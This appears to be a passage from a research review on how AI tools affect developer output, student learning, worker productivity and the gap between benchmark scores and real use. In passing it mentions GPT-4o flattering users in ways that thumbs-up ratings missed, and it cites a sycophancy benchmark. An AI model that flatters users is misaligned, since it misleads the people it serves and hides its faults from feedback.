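In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked this loss across more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have used AI without leaving a trace. The table shows how much output grew at each stage after developers adopted each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under supervision and agents that work by themselves.

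| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases of finished products rose by only 30%. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, and adding newer, supervised agents brought the rise to about 140%. There is no sign that more capable tools deliver less, although the people who adopted each generation of tools may have differed.

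Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At 0, extra code is useless without extra effort, and above 1, enough code can make up for any shortage of effort. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, so code is a poor replacement for effort.

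At this value, if human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code can multiply a stage's output by at most (1 − *θ*)^(−1/3), where *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when the input from the previous stage rises by 1%. If *θ* is 0.5, the limit is 1.26.

The estimate for releases is less certain than the others. Most developers had no releases in the weeks before they adopted AI, so the estimate could not include them. The data cover only public projects, for about 30 weeks per developer, and some software takes longer than that to finish. A release also counts only once, even if it contains more improvements than earlier releases did.

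As a separate check, Demirer and colleagues looked at four sites where software is sold or downloaded. The number of new apps had risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, slightly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

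*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%. Experienced developers appear to benefit, so the slowdown in METR's first trial may have had more to do with how well the developers knew their projects than with how experienced they were.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that work other than coding cannot be an absolute bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of their work, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code they merged. They must have found uses for extra code without doing proportionally more other work, unless much of that code is padding or of little use.

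In a standard economic model where coding is half of the work, producing eight times as much code raises research output per person by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the factor is 1.84 to 2.08 in a more detailed version of the model. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that researchers use AI where it is most valuable, not just where it is fun. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was increasing its overall pace of progress by well under a factor of two. Kwa thinks the two estimates are compatible because that pace also depends on how much computing power the company has.

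## Homework help and what students learn

A developer who gets working code from an agent usually has what they wanted, but a student who gets the right answer to a homework problem may not, because teachers set homework so that students learn to solve such problems themselves. A chatbot can do exactly what the student asks and still leave them worse prepared for the exam. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to test what students can do without the chatbot.

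### A chatbot in Turkish maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn term of 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, in which the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

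The researchers randomly assigned classes to three groups, which differed only in the help available during practice:

- The control group had textbooks and notes.
- The second group could also use GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 with a short prompt to help the student solve the current problem.
- The third group could also use GPT Tutor. It ran the same model, but its prompt included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. The prompt also told the model to give hints and never the full solution.

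The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Adding them together gives these results:

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same. That 17% is an estimated loss of 5.4 points, but the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. In a simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance, the estimated loss was 3.5 points.

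Practice scores were a poor guide to learning for both chatbots. GPT Tutor more than doubled them without any measurable gain on the exam.

The students did not notice this. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than the control group. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't. A satisfaction survey would not have revealed the harm, much as thumbs-up clicks did not reveal the flattery in GPT-4o.

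### Wrong answers or copied answers

GPT Base also often got the maths wrong. The researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made a calculation mistake in 8%. The Hechinger Report says these errors may have contributed to the lower exam scores. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, so it may have avoided the harm because it was accurate rather than because it withheld answers.

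Bastani and colleagues tested this explanation by matching each exam problem with the practice problem it resembled. If wrong methods had misled students, they should have lost the most on exam problems whose practice version GPT Base tended to get wrong. Its wrong methods lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems.

The chatbot's calculation mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. Students who followed the working should have caught more of the calculation mistakes, because they know arithmetic fairly well. The researchers conclude that students were copying answers and using the chatbot as a "crutch". In support of this, 31% of students' first messages to GPT Base simply asked for the answer.

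This doesn't fully rule out the chatbot's errors as a cause. In the same analysis, the estimated loss is 3.5 points, about two thirds of the total, on exam problems whose practice version GPT Base always got right. But the standard error is 2.7 points, so the true loss on those problems could be zero.

GPT Base raised scores by about 36 points on the practice problems it always got right, roughly as much as GPT Tutor did. A more accurate model would therefore probably have raised practice scores much more, but these estimates give no reason to think it would have raised exam scores above the control group's.

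### Three experiments with correct solutions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot the solutions so that it would not give wrong answers. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 US adults. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get the correct answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

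The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how participants did on the last three problems.

| Experiment | Recruited | Correct, after AI help | Correct, control group | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
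| 3. Reading | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but participants with the chatbot could reach 3 by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants remained there. The second experiment based exclusions on a pretest taken without the chatbot, which removed 12% to 13% of each group. The gap in correct answers was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

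Even the 6 points may be slightly too high. In the second experiment, the instructions urged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, while encouraging the AI group to use the chatbot. Some of the control group's lead could come from that advice.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that people gave up more easily after using the chatbot. They suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels harder. But skipping can explain only part of why the AI group got fewer answers right. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in correct answers, so at least some of the loss came from problems that people attempted and got wrong. The AI group had also practised less, since most of its members had let the chatbot do the first problems.

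### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, participants reported how they had used the chatbot.

| Main use of the chatbot | Share of AI group | Correct without help | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| (Control group) | – | 77% | 7% |

The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but not how people used it. People who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions, or better at them, than those who asked for the answer, so we can't conclude that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is harmless.

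The people who never used the chatbot had no more help than the control group but scored 12 points higher on the last problems, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The four groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but its three easy problems could hardly separate good participants from very good ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not necessarily causal.

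A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives only hints. The Turkish experiment came close. Students with GPT Tutor scored 2.8 points higher on the exam than those with GPT Base (confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2). GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions, so some of that difference could be due to accuracy.

The two studies make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Unaided performance fell in the American experiments even though the chatbot had the right answers, so the harm can occur without chatbot errors. Students in the Turkish study had real grades at stake, so the harm isn't limited to paid participants with little reason to try.

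### Trials in which AI improved learning

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with a physics class at Harvard. The 194 undergraduates studied two topics in consecutive weeks, one with the tutor and one in class. A 2024 preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The class was a good comparison because students solved problems together and got feedback from experienced instructors.

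According to KQED, an American public broadcaster, the researchers instructed the tutor to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. They also gave it the feedback notes the lecturer planned to use in class. GPT Tutor had similar safeguards but produced no gain on the exam. However, the physics students were learning new material, while the Turkish students were reviewing topics their teachers had already covered.

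A much larger trial used ordinary language models with little extra software. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people, mostly students, practice tests for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many US graduate schools use for admissions. Between two tests, participants spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Both kinds of tutor could see which questions the student had got wrong, but not the second test.

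The AI tutors raised scores by 6.2 percentage points more than the videos did (confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2), which is one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. On average, AI tutors did 0.6 points worse than human tutors (confidence interval 2.2 points worse to 1.0 better). Handshake AI funded the research and ran the platform that recruited the students.

The trial compared the AI tutor with watching unrelated videos, which is a very weak alternative. No group practised GRE questions alone for an hour, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the tutor and how much from the practice. In the Turkish experiment, the control group did practise, so the comparison was between practice with the chatbot and practice without it.

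Contractor and Reyes (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* and still found a gain. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in half of the sessions could use ChatGPT, with no special prompt to protect learning. Everyone then took a test, and a week later they took another and wrote a second essay, all without help.

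Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 standard deviations). Each test had only a handful of questions, but these students also wrote better essays without AI, by 0.24 standard deviations.

Students with access to AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking for information. This probably helped them on a test of their knowledge of gene editing. It would help less in mathematics, where students need to have practised the procedures they carry out in the exam.

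The participants also knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on it. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it mainly as a tutor, and only 9% let it do the work for them. Those who let it do the work handed in better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. There were probably fewer than ten of them, and they had chosen to use AI this way, so this is weak evidence about the effects of delegation. Students may delegate more when nobody is watching. FutureEd notes that, according to Anthropic, many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

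### Why help can raise or lower learning

Suppose a student has ten practice problems. She can solve three easily and four with some effort, but she would never solve the other three alone. Without help, she solves seven and learns mostly from the four that required effort. If a chatbot gives her all ten answers, her practice score rises to ten, but she doesn't work through those four problems. If it helps only with the three she can't solve alone, she still learns from the four and may learn something from those three as well.

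Whether a chatbot helps therefore depends partly on which problems students bring to it and partly on what they would otherwise have done. A student who would have worked through the problems with a textbook could lose practice by using a chatbot, while one who would have given up or watched unrelated videos has little practice to lose.

A solution can teach something to a student who reads it, so the chatbot doesn't have to withhold every one. Many of the students with GPT Base apparently didn't read theirs. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help.

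In some newer classroom trials, a person decides what kind of help the student gets. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describe a trial from mid-2025 in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 worked with LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. A human tutor read each reply and could edit it before the pupil saw it. Pupils reportedly had better results in this trial and in a second one, also of AI in live mathematics tutoring. Such trials measure what a tutor and a model can do together, which may be quite different from what a pupil gets from a chatbot at home.

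### Stronger models as tutors

Most of these experiments tested a single model, but Northcutt and colleagues compared several. Students learned about as much from Gemini 3.5 Flash as from GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost about 20 times as much, at $21.24 per session. Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest at under 7 cents per session, passed a test of equivalence with human tutors.

A model could count as "equivalent" to human tutors with a true difference of up to 4.1 points, which is a loose standard when the gain from tutoring was only about 6 points. The trial could therefore have missed sizeable differences between individual models.

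Experienced tutors also reviewed the models' lesson plans and practice problems and preferred those by Anthropic's Opus models. But students learned as much from some poorly reviewed models as from human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed made up for weaker teaching. GPT-5.4 mini replied in 1.9 seconds, while GPT-5.5 Pro took 31. In the mathematics sessions, students with faster tutors sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. The verbal sessions showed no such pattern, and other differences between slow and fast models may explain the one in mathematics.

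*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, also found no significant difference between model versions, although GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. The paper suggests that coursework rarely requires more than the older model could do. These results are consistent with a weak link between a model's capability and students' learning, but they don't show that students learn less with more capable models.

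### Tests that come too soon

Researchers usually test students shortly after the help ends, as these four studies show:

| Study | What the control group did | Effect on unaided score | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practised with books and notes | −5.4 points | Same lesson |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solved the same problems alone | −6 points | Within minutes |
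| Northcutt and colleagues | Watched unrelated videos | +6.2 points | Same session |
| Contractor and Reyes | Studied without AI | +7.2, then +3.9 points | Same session, then a week later |

The tests differ too much to compare the sizes of these effects. The delays were also short, so both the harms and the benefits are uncertain. People who gave up quickly after losing GPT-5 might have recovered by the next day, and GRE students might have forgotten what they learned within a month.

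Two studies of longer courses found gains during the course but no clear gains on exams. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which access to an AI tutor raised homework scores by 0.23 standard deviations but did not improve exam results. *LLM Support for Tutors* reports on Tutor CoPilot, which advises human tutors during lessons. With it, 66% of pupils passed the test at the end of a lesson, compared with 62% without it, but end-of-year exam results did not improve significantly. A year's exam covers much more than a few tutored lessons, so a small benefit would be hard to detect.

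### When unaided skill matters

Someone who needs to scale a recipe once has little reason to care whether they could add the fractions themselves tomorrow, so a chatbot that gives the right answer has done everything they need. The adults in the experiments by Liu and colleagues may have felt the same way, and a lower score on three fraction problems probably did them no harm.

Students are in a different position, most obviously because they have to sit exams without help. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are needed to learn others, so a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. Even if a calculator does the fractions, the child still lacks the understanding that algebra builds on.

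People also need skill to check the AI's work. Half of GPT Base's answers were wrong, and students either didn't notice or didn't bother to check. More accurate models make this less of a problem for school mathematics, but people will also give them harder tasks, where mistakes are more difficult to spot. Bastani and colleagues compare relying on AI with relying on autopilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly when it fails.

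The evidence is also mixed for people who learn on the job. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which software developers used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library and then scored substantially worse on a test taken without it. In another experiment, senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the drafts, while the juniors may have been less able to judge them.

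## Workers given models of different strength

A trial that gives some people an AI model and others none measures how much that one model helps. It can't show whether a stronger model would have helped more, and comparing two such trials rarely shows this either. Suppose one trial finds that a weak model saves junior clerks 30% of their time on emails, and another finds that a strong model saves senior lawyers 10% of their time on contracts. The strong model may still be more helpful, because the people and the work also differed. METR's two developer trials have the same problem, since more than the tools changed between them.

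A direct test assigns different models at random to comparable people who do the same tasks. Such tests are rare: *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 earlier studies of programmers working with a language model, and each tested only one model. Cost is one likely reason. Switching from one model to another usually makes less difference than switching from no model to one, and a trial needs about four times as many people to detect an effect half as large.

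### Translators

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or no AI. They translated short English texts, such as a research summary or a passage of fiction, into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more. Without AI, these five took about ten minutes each. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale. Participants earned $10, plus $2 for every text with an average grade of at least 6.

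The experiment ranks models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, as a rough measure of capability. When a model had ten times as much training compute, translators using it took 12.3% less time per text (about 51 seconds), scored 0.25 points higher and earned 16.1% more per minute.

Comparing translators who had AI with those who had none would have hidden much of this. Across all 13 models, the average grade was 4.71 with AI and 4.51 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the models spanned a little over a hundredfold range of compute, and grades rose by 0.25 points with each tenfold increase. Translators with the strongest models therefore scored about half a point higher than those with the weakest, more than twice the average gain from having any model. A trial of a single model could have found a clear gain in quality or none,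 depending on the model.

Translators who took longer than the median on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while faster translators saved 4.9%. Merali calls these groups low-skill and high-skill, though a translator may also be slow because they are careful.

Translation suits a chatbot unusually well. Users can paste in the whole text and get back a complete result, so they can't leave out the decisive fact, as the tenant did with her inventory. But Merali did not grade the models' own translations, so it is unclear whether the translators' work improved as fast as the models did.

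### Consultants, analysts and managers

A second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) makes this comparison for other kinds of work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers again worked with one of 13 models or with none. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included analysing an A/B test, evaluating supplier contracts and correcting a junior analyst's report on investing in Greece. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced peers graded it at least 5 out of 7.

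Merali also had 11 models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and graded the results by the same standard.

| Who did the work | Grade out of 7 | Change in grade per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.52 | – |
| AI alone | about 3.3 to over 6, depending on the model | +0.51 |
| People with AI | 4.34 | −0.03 |

Having AI raised the quality of people's work by about the same amount whether the model was strong or weak. People with the weakest models improved on what those models produced alone. People with the strongest models handed in work that scored about 4.3, although those models alone scored between 5 and 6 or higher.

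The two slopes differ by about 0.54 points, with a standard error of about 0.22 (calculated from the paper's figures), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the slope for people with AI could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to +0.27, so these professionals may have gained as much from better models as the translators did.

Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop there. This is a little odd given the pay scheme, since participants' average grade was below the 5 needed for the bonus. Submitting a top model's answer unchanged would usually have doubled their pay. Participants may not have recognised that the model's version was better than their own. They may also never have seen an answer that good, because they wrote their own prompts. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

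The results on speed are weaker than they first appear. Merali reports that each year of model progress reduced the time per task by 8%. But that calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. If using AI saves time at all, this creates a downward trend even when newer models save no more time than older ones. Among AI users only, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 6% less time per task, with an uncertainty range from 16% less to 6% more.

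Merali uses the 8% to forecast that language models will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The forecast also relies on an 81% rise in earnings per minute among people with AI. Yet these people finished only about two and a half minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not significant. An average of earnings per minute gives a lot of weight to the few people who finish very quickly, so it can rise much more than the typical person's speed.

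AI did not significantly improve grades on tasks that also required other software, such as making a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The models could only chat and had little access to tools, so this result probably doesn't apply to current agents.

### Programmers

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether models with higher benchmark scores make programmers more productive. Their 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to finish as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the others had either autocomplete or a chat window running one of several models. The models had no access to the task description, so participants had to convey what they needed.

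| Model | Average time per task, compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 60 seconds less | (chat only) |

Participants without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Only GPT-3.5 reduced that time by a statistically significant amount. The researchers added GPT-4o after the main study and did not assign it at random, so its ranking in the table is less reliable. No model significantly changed how many tasks people finished, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short.

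Users of models with higher benchmark scores mostly worked faster, but not in proportion to the scores. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on the HumanEval coding benchmark, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Users of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly in time per task.

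The effect of AI also varied by type of task. Participants with AI spent 26.3% less time on reshaping data and 17.1% less on editing existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithmic problems. The researchers took the algorithmic problems from HumanEval, so AI seems to have helped least with the kind of problem that the benchmark measures. They call this breakdown suggestive because each type had only a few tasks.

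Programmers' preferences were a poor guide to which model helped them. They rated CodeLlama-34b less helpful than the smaller CodeLlama-7b (3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.19), although they worked faster with CodeLlama-34b. They also accepted fewer of its suggestions, but that difference could be due to chance. Many participants complained that CodeLlama-34b ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of CodeLlama-7b and GPT-3.5.

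Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it in the editor and then delete it, so whether the code stayed in the program was more informative than whether it was accepted. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the order of the time savings better than acceptance does.

### Quizzes and crosswords in 2022

The idea that a model can perform best alone without being the best one to work with is older than most of this evidence. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) tested it with four models on five tasks, including quizzes and crosswords. Three of the models were versions of GPT-3: TextDavinci, the smaller TextBabbage, and Davinci, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The fourth was Jumbo, from AI21 Labs.

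In the quiz, 342 people answered half of the questions with a model's help. Those using TextDavinci got 69% of these questions right, compared with 48% to 54% for those using the other three models. In two of the five subjects, some models' rankings reversed when people used them. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the worst model alone but tied for best with users. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best alone and Jumbo the worst, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci.

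Each subject had only six questions, and Lee and colleagues say such cases were the minority. They speculate that people used the models to look up relevant facts rather than to get the answer directly. People also learned how to word prompts to get information out of a model. One user found that Davinci responded better to "cancer is caused by" than to "what causes cancer?"

In the crossword task, users' ratings again did not match how much the models helped them. Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one, and on another they did significantly worse with it. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent but false answers misled people. For example, when asked which vice president had resigned, TextDavinci named Richard Nixon, who resigned as president.

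### Exam questions turned into conversations

Chang and colleagues ran a much larger quiz with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. They took their questions from MMLU and removed those with errors. They gave each of 650 online workers three questions to answer alone and nine to answer with an unnamed chatbot that ran one of the two models. Workers earned ten cents for each correct answer on top of a $5 fee.

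The workers could use the chatbot however they liked, but could not copy and paste the question. The table shows accuracy when people went straight to the chatbot. The leads are calculated from the rounded scores.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Llama alone | GPT-4o's lead | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 88% | 11 points | 92% | 86% | 6 points |
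| High-school maths | 85% | 64% | 21 | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| College maths | 73% | 41% | 32 | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| Physics | 97% | 62% | 35 | 84% | 67% | 17 |
| Moral reasoning | 72% | 49% | 23 | 79% | 72% | 7 |

GPT-4o led Llama in every subject when people used the models, but by less than when the models worked alone. Its average lead fell from 25 points to 9 because people with GPT-4o scored about 10 points lower than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama scored about 6 points higher than Llama alone. Most of the gain with Llama came from moral reasoning, where the people in its group scored 79% without any chatbot. Users who already know the answer can ignore a weak model's mistakes, which makes weak and strong models look more alike.

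GPT-4o also gave the larger uplift, raising scores about 20 points above what people achieved alone, compared with about 8 points for Llama. Its 9-point lead in final scores slightly understates how much more it helped, because the people who tested it happened to do a little worse by themselves.

A smaller difference in capability can have no detectable effect. In a pilot with 100 people, Chang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They dropped the smaller model from the main study to collect more answers for each of the other two models.

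The benchmark also predicted poorly which questions people would get right. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. If the users' results had followed the model's own success rates, sampling error alone would have lowered the correlation to about 0.9. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern implicit in the benchmark, in which the user closely restates the question, gets an answer and submits it.

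Collecting thousands of conversations is expensive, so Chang and colleagues also tried to simulate the users. They told GPT-4o to act as a person who had one of the questions. It wrote a first message to the chatbot and, after each reply, either asked something else or chose an answer. At first, the simulated users did too well because they did not make the mistakes people make. The researchers then trained the simulator on real conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

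| Way of predicting users' accuracy on a question | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model alone, with free-form answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated users before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated users after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated users predicted real results less well than testing the model alone did. After training, they did better, though only slightly for Llama. Their typical error also fell, from 19 to 15 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 23 to 17 for Llama. The training and test conversations came from the same study and the same two chatbots, so the simulator may do worse with other models or tasks.

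### Where the advantage held, shrank or vanished

A newer experiment suggests that the advantage of a larger model can level off. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), participants worked with assistants that search documents before answering, using models with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. People did significantly better with the 8-billion-parameter model than with the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model brought no significant further improvement. They still considered the 70-billion model more reliable than the 8-billion one. With all three models, people and assistant together did better than the assistant alone.

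| Comparison | Stronger model's advantage alone | Advantage with users |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, tenfold compute | Not measured | 12.3% less time, +0.25 points |
| Analysis and writing, tenfold compute | +0.51 points | None detected in quality |
| Coding, CodeLlama-34b over 7b (chat) | 19% higher benchmark score | 22.8% faster |
| Coding, GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama-34b (chat) | 85% higher benchmark score | 8.3% faster, not significant |
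| Exam questions, GPT-4o over Llama | 25 points | 9 points, or 5 if users answered first |
| Document search, 8 over 3 billion parameters | – | Significantly better |
| Document search, 70 over 8 billion parameters | – | No significant difference |

None of these comparisons shows a reversal. The clearest reversals with people in these experiments were in the two quiz subjects, which had six questions each. Partner games produced stronger reversals, but in those games the program had to coordinate its moves with a partner's.

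The stronger model had a clear advantage where users could hand over a whole task, as in translation, and where the weaker model was too poor to be much use, as in coding with CodeLlama-7b. The advantage was smaller where people had to describe the problem themselves or already knew many of the answers, and it was absent where professionals reworked drafts that were better than their own writing. This pattern is a guess, because the experiments differ in many ways and none varied these conditions while keeping the models and tasks fixed.

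A study can also find "no significant difference" when a useful difference exists. The study comparing GPT-3.5 with CodeLlama-34b was too small to rule out that programmers with GPT-3.5 were up to a quarter faster than those with CodeLlama-34b.

Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and people used them through a chat window or autocomplete. A current agent can open files itself and take over more of the task, which could restore some of the stronger model's advantage. It could also produce more work than the user can check.

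## How evaluations miss the gap, and which designs catch it

Developers want tests that are cheap, repeatable and easy to score. The easiest way to make such tests is to leave out most of the interaction between a system and its user. Each of the cases so far shows something these tests omit.

If testers supply complete, well-worded input, they won't discover that users omit symptoms, as many did in the UK medical trial. A test that ends after one reply can't show whether the chatbot would ever have asked the vomiting patient about diabetes. A proxy grader, such as a suite of unit tests, may pass patches that maintainers would reject. Testing AI game partners without people hid how often they would collide with a human cook. GPT Base looked helpful in the short term because students' practice scores rose before their exam scores fell. An average across all translators would have hidden that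 slower ones gained about four times as much from a stronger model as faster ones.

These conditions are reasonable for measuring capability. They mislead when someone reads the score as delivered performance.

### Six designs compared

| Design | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | What the system can do when it has all the facts | Anything that depends on the user | Low, and reusable for each new model |
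| Expert review | Poor work that passes automated checks | Whether the user understands the answer and acts on it | Skilled people's time for every answer |
| Simulated users | A system that fails to ask for missing facts | Vague, stubborn or confused behaviour | Low per conversation, but checking the simulator takes real users |
| Satisfaction ratings | Faults that users notice and dislike | Errors they can't detect, and later harm | Low |
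| Records of real use | Real requests, long conversations and rare problems | What would have happened without the system | Low for the company that holds them, but outsiders rarely have access |
| Randomized trial | Uplift, including harm that users don't notice | Rare harms, and effects after the trial ends | High: often months of work and hundreds of people |

Expert judgment is also a proxy, since students learned as much from some poorly reviewed AI tutors as from human ones.

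Only a randomized trial measures uplift directly, and even a trial can mismeasure it, as METR's did when developers withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most. If a trial also tests the AI alone on the same tasks, as ChatBench did, it can measure the level gap as well.

### The same questions through a chat window

A chatbot can do worse than its benchmark score suggests even when the user words the question perfectly. Researchers usually test a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it prompts directly. Most people use a website or app, where the company adds hidden instructions and chooses the settings.

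Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked each question five times through the API and five times through the chatbot interface. To keep the comparison fair, they opened a new chat for every question, disabled memory and submitted the prompts to both within seconds of each other. They also turned off tools such as web search or, where Gemini did not allow this, told it not to search.

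Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The average gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, but it varied far more from one test to another:

| System and test | API | Chat interface | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, sycophancy | 72.6% | 44.2% | 28.4 points |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, everyday reasoning (WinoGrande) | 94.0% | 75.0% | 19.0 |
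| Claude Opus 4.6, science questions (ARC) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, predicting how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 88.3% | 91.3% | −3.0 |

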